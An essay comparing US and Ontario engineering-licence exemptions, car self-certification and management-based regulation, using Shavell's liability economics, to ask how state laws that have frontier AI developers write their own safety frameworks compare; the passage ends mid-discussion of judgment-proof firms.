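# Statutory exemptions that delegate safety standards to firms, and what they imply for frontier AI

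## How a law can leave safety to the firm it covers

In the United States, a consulting engineer who designs a public building must hold a state licence and put their seal on the final plans. An engineer employed by a manufacturer or a gas utility may need neither, even where a mistake could kill bystanders. This is because many state licensing laws contain an "industrial exemption," which lets a firm's employees do engineering for that firm without a licence. Defenders of the exemption argue that the firm's own procedures and its liability for accidents protect the public well enough.

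Other laws use similar reasoning but leave less to the firm. American car makers certify their own cars, and meat plants write their own plans for preventing contamination. State laws from 2025 and 2026 require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish and follow safety rules that they largely write themselves. Whether we can learn anything about AI from the record of engineering depends on how similar these arrangements are, and comparing them first requires some definitions.

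### Licence, responsible charge and seal

Each state has a board that issues engineering licences to individuals. The boards act together through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which drafts a model statute for legislatures to adopt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines engineering broadly to include the design of products and machines as well as buildings, wherever the work could affect public health, safety and welfare. To become a professional engineer (PE) under *Chapter 471 Engineering* of the Florida Statutes (2024), for example, an applicant typically needs an approved four-year degree, passes in two examinations and at least four years of engineering experience.

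A licensing law determines who may exercise engineering judgement, but leaves technical choices such as the thickness of a beam to building codes and the engineer. Its central concept is responsible charge, which NCEES defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. Under the Florida board's rule, *Definitions* in the Florida Administrative Code, the engineer must personally make every decision that could endanger the public, or review and approve it before anyone carries it out. Those decisions include the choice of design standards, materials and test methods. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt about having made them. Reviewing only the finished drawings would be unlikely to meet this requirement. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an association that campaigns for wider licensing,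 likewise says in a position statement that the engineer in responsible charge should take part from conception to completion.

States differ on whether responsible charge includes liability. The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility" in its definition, while Florida's rule leaves out financial liability. Florida deals with liability elsewhere, which narrows the difference. An engineer there who practises through a company remains personally liable for their own negligence, with one statutory exception, and the company is liable too.

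An engineer's seal ties a document to the person in responsible charge of the work. In Florida, a licensed engineer must sign, date and seal every final drawing, plan or report that goes into the public record or to the owner. Under *Use of seal* in the Oklahoma Administrative Rules, the seal means that the licensee did the work or had responsible charge of it. A Florida engineer who wants to reuse plans sealed by another engineer must be able to re-create all of the original work independently, and by sealing the plans takes over full professional and legal responsibility for them. An engineer who seals work done without his or her supervision risks a fine of up to $5,000 for each offence and the loss of the licence.

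Licensing also leaves safety decisions in private hands, but it assigns them to a named person whom the state has examined and can bar from practice. In *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), NSPE argues that the public needs someone in the chain of decision whose duty to safety comes before everything else, and that exempt engineers do not have the same legal and ethical obligations as licensed ones. NSPE is not neutral, because it represents licensed engineers, who stand to gain from a wider licensing requirement. Its legal point still holds, since a board cannot stop engineers from doing exempt work by revoking a licence they do not need for it.

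Florida's exemption is broad. *Qualifications for practice; exemptions* in the Florida Statutes (2025) exempts manufacturers' full-time employees who design, make or service the firm's products, full-time employees of regulated utilities, and defence and aerospace companies and their contractors. Local offices must refuse a building permit when the application shows a breach of the licensing law, but this rule does not apply to exempt work.

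### Four questions about a safety law

Many different arrangements are called self-regulation, and in most of them the company does at least some of its own checking. Four questions help tell them apart.

1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who checks compliance?
3. Who can stop the activity?
4. Who pays for harm?

Who sets the safety limit matters most for how much freedom a firm has. A company that picks its own limit decides how much risk the public should bear, while a company that tests its product against a government limit does not, even though it may cheat or make errors. For checking and stopping a product, timing matters a lot, because if an official can act only after the product is in use, the public has already borne part of the risk. Payment for harm comes last and depends on a victim or regulator being able to trace the harm to the firm.

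Few exemptions let the company answer all four questions itself. William Bracken, a structural engineer who chaired Florida's licensing board in 2015 and 2016, explained the industrial exemption in an article for the board. On his account, the state protects the public by licensing engineers who offer their services to the public, and it relies on product safety standards and product liability when engineers work on their employer's products. An exempt engineer's work may therefore still be subject to many other laws. The exemption removes the personal duty of a licensed individual, and with it the board's power to discipline that individual. The remaining protection depends on the product, because some products are subject to detailed government standards and others to almost none.

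The table applies the questions to ordinary licensing and to five arrangements that give the firm a larger part.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard? | Who checks compliance? | Who can stop the activity? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineering (public buildings) | Government, through codes; the engineer fills the gaps | The engineer in responsible charge; permit offices | Permit offices; the licensing board, by suspending the engineer | The engineer and the engineer's firm |
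| Full exemption (in-house engineers) | The firm, where no other rule applies | The firm | Other regulators or courts, but not the licensing board | The firm |
| Delegated certification (aircraft) | Government | Employees of the firm, acting for the government | Government, by refusing or withdrawing approval | The firm |
| Self-certification (cars) | Government | The firm before sale; government tests afterwards | Government, mainly through recalls | The firm |
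| Management-based regulation (meat plants) | The firm, within government criteria | The firm; inspectors or auditors under some laws | The regulator, if the plan or the product falls short | The firm |
| Voluntary commitment | The firm | The firm | The firm, unless some other law applies | The firm, if a court holds it liable |

The last column hardly varies. In every row the firm may have to pay for the harm it causes, so liability alone cannot distinguish a strict regime from a lax one. The main differences are in the first three columns.

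Delegated certification is the hardest of the six to classify. The government writes the standard and grants the formal approval, but it appoints the manufacturer's employees to determine on its behalf whether the design complies. The Federal Aviation Administration works this way with large aircraft makers. These employees exercise government authority while the manufacturer pays them, and the arrangement depends on how well the agency supervises them.

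### Self-certification: the case of cars

Car makers self-certify their vehicles, but their discretion is limited. Under a federal statute of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for vehicles and for items such as tyres, seat belts and child seats. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Objective terms allow someone outside the company to test a car and reach the same result.

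The manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets every applicable standard and fixes a permanent label to it. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, though regulators in many other countries do, under a system called type approval. A new manufacturer has until 30 days after production begins to identify itself to the agency. Under *49 USC 30115*, a person may not issue a certificate if they have reason to know, using reasonable care, that it is false or misleading in a material respect.

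The government sets the required level of performance, but the manufacturer has some choice over how to satisfy itself that a car reaches it. In a notice on vehicle testing, NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own compliance tests. A manufacturer can certify a vehicle without designing it so that those tests are possible.

The agency's main power comes after sale. If either NHTSA or the manufacturer finds that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety-related defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer resists. The duty to remedy defects is wider than the standards because it also covers equipment for which no standard exists. A manufacturer that has honestly certified its cars to every standard may therefore still have to repair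 a million of them for a danger that no standard covers. Civil penalties can reach $27,168 per violation.

A weakness of self-certification is that the first buyers drive a car no official has examined. It also requires an objective standard, which is possible to write for a seat belt or a brake hose because engineers know what to measure. When engineers do not know what to measure, a regulator can give the firm little to certify against.

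### Management-based regulation

One response to that difficulty is to regulate the firm's planning. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, and David Lazer, a political scientist, named this method management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares it with two older methods. A technology standard prescribes equipment or steps. A performance standard prescribes a result, such as a maximum level of contamination, and leaves the means open. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it, without prescribing the means or the result.

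Since 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to use a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). The plant first lists the hazards at each stage of processing, then identifies the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each of these points, the plant chooses a limit, a way of checking it and a schedule for the checks. It must also plan what to do when a reading passes the limit, including how to keep the affected food off the market. No official has to approve the plan in advance, but inspectors can read the plan and its records and take their own samples. The plant breaks the law if its plan fails to meet the government's requirements or if contaminated food leaves the building.

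Chemical plants work under a similar rule. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule that requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in their processes, write procedures to reduce the risk and make sure staff follow them.

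Coglianese and Lazer expect the method to work well where firms differ greatly and where regulators cannot easily measure the harm they want to prevent. It lets the people who know most about the risk make the decisions, and managers may comply more readily with rules they helped to make. But it also reduces public control. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described the method as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated firm. Officials must then judge whether a company's management is good without a settled definition of good management.

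Management-based regulation is still very different from an exemption because the government keeps the power to oversee firms. According to Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, the government directs firms to regulate themselves but reserves the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. A Florida manufacturer with exempt engineers does not have to give the licensing board a plan, and the board has nothing to inspect. The reserved power can be strong or weak. A regulator that may reject a poor plan before work begins has much more power than one that can only punish a firm for departing from a plan, whatever the plan contains.

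### Where the AI laws fit

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each statute sets its own threshold. A safety framework is a developer's document stating how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when no US law required it.

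The state laws of 2025 and 2026 made that promise a duty for the companies they cover. These laws have the main features of management-based regulation, since the developer must write, publish and follow a plan, and the government leaves most of the plan's content to the developer. Their emphasis on publication also fits, because Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers attend to the harm their firm may cause.

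Some scholars regard this as the right model for AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic for the technology. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), summarises their reason, which is that AI is too heterogeneous for prescriptive rules. Heterogeneity is one of the conditions that Coglianese and Lazer had identified two decades earlier. Coglianese and Crum compare flexible rules to a leash, which gives an animal room to move but protects other people only while somebody holds it firmly. They accept that flexible rules for AI will also demand human oversight, so their argument does not support leaving developers alone.

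An exemption in the strict sense excuses a firm from a safeguard that the law otherwise requires. The new AI statutes instead add duties where few existed before. No state requires a licence to train a frontier model, so there was no such requirement to lift. Anyone who treats these statutes as another industrial exemption therefore has to argue that the two are alike. The best argument comes from the first of the four questions. If officials can penalise a developer for breaking its framework but cannot reject the framework as too weak, then the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, as does a manufacturer with exempt engineers and no product standard to meet. The developer must still publish its decision and abide by it, which the licensing law does not require of the manufacturer. How much that difference matters depends on whether anyone outside the company can tell a good framework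 from a bad one and act on that judgement in time.

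## The engineering industrial exemption: wording, origins and attempts at repeal

An exemption clause usually takes up only a few lines of a licensing law, and its effect depends on the exact wording. Florida, Massachusetts and Ontario all have one, but each exempts different people for different kinds of work.

### What the clauses say

The Florida Statutes allow only licensed engineers to practise engineering, with ten exceptions. The exception for manufacturers covers "regular full-time employees" of a business that is not itself an engineering practice, provided their engineering is limited to "the design or fabrication of manufactured products" and the servicing of those products. Consulting firms and a manufacturer's outside contractors therefore cannot use it. The exception has no other conditions. It applies however dangerous the product is, and does not require the employee to have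 a degree, the firm to carry insurance or anyone to review the design.

Florida has recently loosened the wording. In 2022 the statute referred to employees of a "corporation", but by 2025 it said "business organization", which also includes partnerships and other kinds of firm. The only amendment listed between those years was made in 2024.

A broader clause for utilities exempts the regular full-time employees of any company regulated by the state's Public Service Commission or either of two federal commissions, whatever engineering they do for it. This is apparently because another agency already oversees the company, but the clause applies even if that agency never reviews the engineering. The aerospace clause is broader still, because it also covers contract workers, subcontractors and independent contractors.

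The legislature wrote safety limits into two of the other exceptions. Landowners may do their own engineering on their own property, but not where the work affects public safety or the safety of employees. Public officers may work without a licence only on projects that cost $10,000 or less. Manufacturers face neither limit. The restrictions on exempt engineers mostly concern titles and customers. Bracken explains that exempt engineers may not call themselves professional engineers, and that a business may not offer engineering services to the public without a separate certificate.

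Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 81R*, the state's licensing law may not be read to affect engineering by employees of a corporation "engaged in manufacturing, research or development operations". The work must relate to the corporation's research or to the making, sale, installation, maintenance or repair of its products or those of its parent companies and affiliates. Because installation is covered, exempt engineers can also work on a product at the customer's site. Research unrelated to the company's products may not be mainly about building fixed works for the general public, which is traditionally the work of licensed engineers, so a manufacturer could not design a public bridge under the research exemption.

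A separate Massachusetts clause exempts utilities and telecommunications companies for work that their people do in their jobs and for the company's benefit. It had no safety limit until the end of 2018, when the legislature responded to that year's gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley. *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas* (2018) withdrew the exemption from gas company work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The Department of Public Utilities decides which work that is. A professional engineer must stamp the plans for it, and the company must keep them on its premises, where the department may audit them. The department's regulation, *Use of Professional Engineers for Gas Utility Work*, allows companies to apply for exceptions. Other utilities keep the full exemption.

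Ontario's clause is the narrowest. Section 12(3)(a) of the Government of Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990) allows a person without a licence to do engineering on "machinery or equipment, other than equipment of a structural nature", if it is for the employer's use in making products in its own facilities. For example, the clause covers the press that stamps out a car door, but the design of the car falls under the ordinary licensing rule. The clause has no training requirement, so a technician or a tradesperson may rely on it as well as a graduate engineer. The next clause in the act allows unlicensed people to do any engineering for which a licensed engineer takes responsibility, so section 12(3)(a) matters only where no licensed engineer has taken responsibility.

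These differences determine who bears the risk. A badly designed machine in an Ontario factory is most likely to injure workers nearby, while a badly designed product from Florida can injure customers and bystanders anywhere.

### How licensing spread and firms escaped it

American engineering licensing began in Wyoming as a response to inaccurate maps. When Clarence Johnston became State Engineer in 1903, anyone who wanted to irrigate land with public water had to apply for a permit and file a map of the streams, canals and fields. According to NCEES's *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020), Johnston discovered that lawyers and notaries were drawing the maps and signing them as engineers or surveyors, which left the state with confused and inaccurate records. He and some colleagues drafted a licensing bill, and the legislature passed it in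 1907 despite opposition from people who had profited from the lack of rules. Johnston later wrote that the maps changed astonishingly within a few months.

Louisiana followed in 1908, Illinois began to regulate structural engineers in 1915 and Florida joined in 1917. Six more states passed laws in 1919. NCEES dates the last state law to 1947. Stuart Walesh, a civil engineer and leading critic of exemptions, gives 1950 in Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022), probably because the article also counts the District of Columbia and the then territories of Alaska and Hawaii. Walesh also writes that engineering disasters often prompted the later laws. That may be right for some states, but Wyoming's law was meant to stop unqualified people from signing documents on which the government relied.

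The fullest history of the exemption is a 2015 article by the legal scholar Paul Spinden, *The Enigma of Engineering's Industrial Exemption to Licensure*. According to Bracken's summary, the leaders of industrial firms and public utilities fought back against licensing laws in about 1940. They asked legislatures to exempt their employees rather than repeal the laws. In return, the firms would take responsibility for their engineers' work and pay for harm caused by their carelessness, so in the leaders' view the public did not need the licence as well. Walesh gives the same date and describes the same bargain.

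In *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, Mark Golden (2017), then NSPE's executive director, reports a different account. Some people see the exemption as a concession without which industry would have blocked the licensing laws. On that account, the exemptions came with the laws rather than afterwards. Maryland, at least, fits this account. Its 1939 code already exempted the officers and employees of corporations engaged in interstate commerce, which would have included many large manufacturers and railways, and the surrounding provisions date from an act of the same year.

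The two accounts are compatible. States that had licensed engineers since the 1910s would have had to amend their laws to add an exemption, while a state that legislated in the late 1930s could include one from the start. "About 1940" therefore probably refers to when the campaign became organised. Golden adds that legislatures have since refined many of the exemptions and often widened them.

Some opposition to the exemption has come from outside the licensing bodies. In February 1977 the board of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members include many engineers in industry, called for abolishing the exemption. Morton Fine (1977), in *Engineering registration and the law*, described the vote as potentially momentous. Fine worked for the national council of licensing boards, and IEEE's magazine had commissioned the article to give members a neutral account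 of how licensing worked. Forty-five years later, Walesh reported that nearly every state still had exemptions.

### Why published counts disagree

Stephanie Hamilton (2019), in *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption*, gave two figures for NSPE, and Walesh gave two more in 2022.

| Count | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 53 states and territories | Exemptions "in some form", in any sector | Hamilton |
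| 30 states | Exemptions that federal investigators wanted removed after the Merrimack Valley explosions | Walesh |
| 16 states | Exemptions for public utilities | Hamilton |
| 2 states (Arkansas and Oklahoma) | No exemption law | Walesh |

The largest figure is high because NSPE uses the term "industrial exemption" for any rule that lets someone practise engineering without a licence, including rules for government employees. Counting only exemptions for manufacturers would give a lower number. A very broad definition would include the unlicensed assistants of licensed engineers, whom Florida and Massachusetts list among their exceptions. Few people would call that a gap in the law, since a licensed engineer is responsible for the work.

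The figure of 53 may also agree with Walesh's claim about Arkansas and Oklahoma. NCEES has 55 member jurisdictions (the 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories), so 53 would remain if two had no exemption. However, Hamilton does not name the exceptions, and Golden used a total of 54 states and territories, which would leave only one without an exemption.

The gap between 16 and 30 arises because some exemptions cover utilities without naming them. Florida's names them. West Virginia's engineering law exempts work on or in connection with property that a business owns or leases, provided that the business does not offer the service to the public and no other law requires a licensed engineer. A gas company could rely on that clause for its own pipes, although it does not mention gas. A search of statutes for the word "utility" would therefore miss West Virginia. The National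 Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosions, was concerned with where a gas company may use unlicensed engineers, whatever the wording of the exemption. A figure of 31 states is also cited for gas work, and it would match Walesh's 30 if it includes Massachusetts.

Some exemptions do not appear in any statute. Golden notes that in some places their scope depends on how a board interprets its rules, or on custom. An NCEES task force tried to allow for this when it compiled a table of exemptions in 2013. It used each jurisdiction's statutes and rules and, as NSPE (2014) reported, information from the licensing boards. States cannot require federal employees to hold a licence without federal consent, because the US Constitution places federal law above state law. Some federal agencies require one anyway, including the Army Corps of Engineers, which has long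 done so for its higher-level engineering posts.

These totals are several years old. Walesh wrote in 2022 that several states had removed their gas exemptions or were considering it, so the gas total is probably lower now. The main clauses for manufacturers in Florida and Massachusetts were still in force in 2025.

### The engineering societies disagree

NSPE wants legislatures to phase out the exemptions, but only for engineers in responsible charge of work that could affect public health, safety or welfare. A manufacturer could still employ a hundred unlicensed engineers under one licensed engineer who controlled the work and took responsibility for it. Golden stresses this limit and complains that most policymakers miss it.

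The society's case for licensing is modest too. Hamilton compares a licence to a seat belt, which improves the odds of surviving a crash but does not guarantee survival or prevent crashes. On this view, unlicensed engineers are not incompetent, and licensed ones will still make mistakes.

The comparison is useful but makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers have measured how many lives seat belts save, although nobody has done the same for engineering licences. Walesh, who believes that exemptions encourage firms to put profit before safety, concedes that no one has yet produced data showing that they cause deaths or injuries, and relies instead on professional judgement and a reading of past disasters. Golden admits that it is impossible to know how many failures licensing has prevented. Critics of the exemption therefore argue mostly by analogy. Walesh points out that hospitals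 do not let unlicensed people take charge of surgery, and that the engineering societies' own codes of ethics require members to put public safety first.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) defends the exemption in *Industrial Exemption*, a short position statement that its public affairs arm issued in 2014. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) endorsed it. ASME encourages its members to become licensed, and it supports the exemption only for companies that are "properly insured" and have policies, procedures and safeguards good enough to ensure that they comply with laws, standards and best practices. It reasons that such companies have enough at stake in the safety of their operations and products to protect employees and the public adequately.

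The clauses for manufacturers in Florida, Massachusetts and Ontario require neither insurance nor written design procedures. A Florida manufacturer with neither qualifies for the exemption on the same terms as a large and careful one, and no official checks whether a manufacturer has them. ASME's argument therefore supports a narrower exemption than the one these legislatures enacted. A legislature that acted on ASME's statement would have to make firms prove they are insured and submit their procedures to someone, which would turn the exemption into a form of management-based regulation.

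ASME's second argument is that, without the exemption, an engineer in responsible charge would need a licence in each state where the company's work requires one, and the states have different rules, especially on continuing education. ASME calls this an "unnecessary burden" with no added benefit to the public. The licensing boards founded their national council in 1920 largely because of the same problem, as engineers had to register separately in every state. At the council's second meeting, delegates spent most of their time on how to recognise each other's licences.

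This is a good reason to reform licensing, but it does not show that exempt work is safe. ASME seems to accept this. It ends its statement by offering to reconsider its support for the exemption if the overwhelming majority of boards adopt a streamlined system for recognising each other's licences, with similar education requirements. ASME would have little reason to offer this if it believed licensing added nothing to a well-run company's own safeguards. It would also want any repeal phased in, to protect the jobs of unlicensed engineers already in charge of work.

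### South Carolina narrows a wider exemption

In 2013 South Carolina's exemption covered only utilities supervised by the state's Public Service Commission and a federal agency. That spring a bill to extend it to any manufacturer moved quickly through the state House. NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013), written from the opponents' side, reports that two representatives who were licensed engineers alerted the licensing board and the state's society of professional engineers. A senator with an engineering degree then slowed the bill so that others could examine it.

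Theresa Hodge, who chaired the board, told a Senate committee that a rushed expansion could harm the public. She praised the state's large manufacturers, including Boeing and BMW, and said the board did not want to cause them hardship. But no company had raised a concern about licences during the board's review of the licensing law, which began in August 2012.

The opponents did not expect to defeat the bill outright, and the version that Governor Nikki Haley signed in June was a compromise. It exempts people who provide engineering services to a company that operates in the state with a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which a company needs to mass-produce aircraft. The company may not sell engineering services to the public. The exemption covers the design, construction and maintenance of aeroplanes and of manufacturing equipment.

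The final law was easier to justify than the first draft. A maker of garden furniture may have no safety regulator apart from the courts and workplace inspectors, whereas the holder of an FAA certificate answers to a specialist agency that can withdraw its permission to build. The legislators in effect accepted that a company's own interest in safety was not enough and that a government body had to oversee it. The protection therefore depends on how well the FAA oversees manufacturers, and the FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees.

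### Ontario repeals its exception and then restores it

Ontario came closer than South Carolina to deciding directly whether an exemption should exist. *Repeal of the Industrial Exception Data Gathering and Analysis Research Project* (2017), from Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), the body that licenses the province's engineers, dates the exception in section 12(3)(a) to 1984. The legislature introduced it together with a limited licence and the rule on supervised work, so that technicians and tradespeople could work on production machinery as part of an engineering team. In PEO's view, the other two changes were enough to achieve this, because both keep a licensed engineer on the team, and the exception only left a gap. No other Canadian province has an exception as wide, though Newfoundland has a very limited one for the design of special production machinery.

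In October 2010 the legislature voted to repeal the exception as part of the Open for Business Act, but the repeal would take effect only on a date proclaimed by the government. In January 2013 the province's attorney general announced that it would take effect on March 1, giving companies about five weeks' notice. The government soon moved the date to September 1 to give them more time to comply, as Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Ontario Government extends date of "industrial exception" repeal* (2013) reported. On June 12 it cancelled the September date and did not set another.

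Manufacturers had lobbied hard in the meantime. Ian Howcroft of their trade association, Canadian Manufacturers & Exporters (CME), called in *CME Policy Brief* for a full analysis of the costs and benefits of repeal. Design Engineering's *Ontario abandons repeal of Engineering Act's industrial exception* lists the costs CME had in mind. Companies would have to pay licence fees, higher wages for licensed engineers and larger insurance premiums, and review their operations to find out which tasks counted as professional engineering.

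Manufacturers estimated that repeal would cost as much as $196 million, according to PEO's *Update on the Repeal of the Industrial Exception* (2016). PEO estimated $1.7 million, assuming that repeal would affect only 7 per cent of manufacturing sites. PEO had also arranged a one-year transition and, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Ontario shocks PEO over industrial exception* (2013), offered to cover almost half of the licence fee for anyone who newly needed a licence. The government declined to work with PEO on a joint estimate. PEO could not compel companies to supply figures and decided that its own survey would be of little value, so neither estimate was independently checked.

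PEO then looked for evidence that the exception was hurting people. Its research project began in December 2014, and the subtitle of the final report, "Determining an Evidence-Based Case to Support the Repeal", shows that PEO already favoured repeal. The researchers read 833 press releases about successful prosecutions by Ontario's Ministry of Labour between 2005 and 2015, and found 320 cases that involved production machinery. Using court files, they narrowed these to 89 cases in which an employee's design or modification might have caused an injury. PEO then requested the ministry's investigation reports under freedom of information law, and getting them took more than a year.

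The reports described 99 separate events, 91 of which involved production machinery. The researchers attributed 41 of the 91 to missing or neglected procedures, 28 to missing or inadequate guards and 22 to faulty equipment. In four they concluded that unlicensed people had done critical engineering work:

- In 2004, at National Steel Car in Hamilton, part of a hydraulic jack assembly failed and killed a worker. Unlicensed employees had designed the tool, although a company procedure reserved such work for its process engineering department. The court fined the company $200,000.
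- In 2005, at J.S.W. Manufacturing in Bracebridge, loose material in a hydraulic press struck a worker in the face. Unlicensed employees had designed and built the press. The fine was $50,000.
- In 2006, at Excelcon Steel in Stittsville, steel columns rolled off a home-made cart with no side rails and crushed a worker to death. The company had no engineers on its staff. The fine was $130,000.
- In 2010, at Con Cast Pipe in Guelph, a metal form for casting concrete burst and put a worker in a coma for 15 days. Its design had not allowed for the pressure of the wet concrete, and investigators found no sign that an engineer had prepared it. The fine was $55,000.

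These cases show that unlicensed people in Ontario were doing dangerous engineering, sometimes badly, but they are weaker evidence against the exception itself. PEO acknowledges that some of the work, including work that led to deaths, was "not strictly under the industrial exception". If the exception did not cover that work, the licensing law already prohibited it, and repeal would not have changed that. PEO replies that companies may be reading the exception more broadly than the legislature intended. That is plausible, and a rule with no exception would be harder to misread, but better enforcement of the existing law might have done as much. PEO's president, George Comrie, left out the acknowledgement that some of the work fell outside the exception when he appeared before a legislative committee in February 2017. *End of Repeal Opens New Doors* (Brown and Keidan, 2017) records that he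 told the members new research had linked at least four incidents and two deaths to the exception.

The study also has no comparison group of machines designed by licensed engineers, so it cannot establish whether a licence would have lowered the injury rate. PEO pointed out that Ontario's manufacturing sector had a higher death rate than the rest of Canada, where the exception did not exist. But provinces differ in their industries and in how they record accidents, and the injury rate in Ontario's factories fell steadily from 2000 to 2014 while the exception remained in force.

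But four is probably an undercount. The ministry won more than 8,000 convictions for safety offences in roughly the same period and issued press releases for only about a tenth of them. It kept no searchable record of faults in the design or modification of equipment, and did not assess who was accountable for the engineering behind an accident. It would therefore have found little evidence of injuries caused by bad engineering even if there had been many.

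Ontario had another safeguard, a safety review that some machinery must pass before use. The ministry told PEO that compliance was high. Among the 91 events, PEO found eight in which the company had completed a review and seven in which it had skipped a legally required one. For 53 events, PEO could not tell from the files whether there had been a review. In five of the eight completed reviews, the company had not carried out the recommendations.

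By the time PEO finished the study, the government had decided to keep the exception permanently. It announced this in November 2015, and in June 2016 it introduced a bill to cancel the repeal, as part of a package of changes to more than 50 statutes. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Ontario government cuts red tape* (2016) quotes the government's reason, which was to give businesses "more flexibility in hiring non-engineers" to work on machinery. This is an argument about cost and convenience, and the government presented the whole package as a way to reduce the regulatory burden on business.

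Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Ontario government decides to keep controversial "industrial exemption"* (2015) reports that Engineers Canada, the profession's national body, objected to the exception because differing licensing rules make it harder for engineers to move between provinces. ASME had also cited a lack of uniform rules, but to defend the exemption in the United States. Both arguments favour uniformity, which a country could achieve by exempting industry in every province or state, or in none.

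The legislature passed the bill on March 2, 2017, and the repeal can no longer take effect. Section 12(3)(a) was still in the act in 2025. PEO and the Ministry of Labour did agree to share information and meet regularly about workplace safety. This may make the next study easier.

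## The argument for exempting firms, and whether liability can replace a standard

Defenders of the industrial exemption have rarely set out their full argument. ASME's statement is a single paragraph, and Ontario's government mainly cited cost and flexibility. The strongest version of the argument has four premises.

1. Incentive: a firm has to pay for the harm it causes, so it has good reason to prevent it.
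2. Knowledge: a firm knows its own technology better than any outsider does.
3. Internal review: the firm's own staff check its work as well as an outside body would.
4. Government supervision: public agencies keep enough oversight to step in when a firm falls short.

The argument for exempting firms is that a further safeguard, such as a licensed engineer in responsible charge, would cost money without making anyone much safer.

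The argument is appealing partly because it does not require firms to be public-spirited. A firm that wants to avoid paying for accidents will use what it knows and listen to its reviewers, which leaves the government to deal with the exceptions. But this also makes the incentive premise the most important of the four. Engineers may understand a danger and report it to their managers, and the firm may still do nothing if the fix costs more than it expects to lose from accidents.

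### When liability is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has worked out when the incentive premise holds. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. With no precautions, the chance of the accident is 15 per cent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10 per cent, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

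A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same three totals and also chooses moderate care, so no official has to work out the right level or require it. A firm that never had to pay for harm would take no care.

Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives its maker another reason to be careful. Bystanders have no such influence, so their safety depends more on the firm's fear of being sued.

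The example assumes that the firm can pay and that its victims sue. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that appeared in a law journal the following year, identifies four things that should decide between liability and regulation: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the two conditions about payment into a formula. The firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make this total as small as possible:

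*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and *q* is the chance that someone sues after one. The last term is the harm, *h*, or the firm's assets, *y*, whichever is smaller. The level of spending that is best for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two totals match only if a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care.

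### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $300 million would cut the chance of this from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion in assets, so the precaution is worth only 1 per cent of that, or $100 million, to its owners. Buying it would leave them $200 million worse off, so they would not buy it, even if they knew the risk exactly and expected a court to take all the firm's assets if the harm occurred.

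The same calculation gives different answers for richer firms and for firms that victims may not sue.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Chance of paying after an accident | Value of the precaution to them | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | Certain | $1 billion | Yes |
| Firm with $10 billion | $10 billion | Certain | $100 million | No |
| Firm with $50 billion | $50 billion | Certain | $500 million | Yes |
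| Firm with $200 billion | $100 billion | 1 in 4 | $250 million | No |

If a suit is certain, the firm needs at least $30 billion at stake before the precaution pays for itself. That sum should include the future profits its owners would lose if it collapsed, so a company with few factories and a high share price may have more reason for care than its balance sheet suggests. But a rich company may be able to shield itself by putting its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary.

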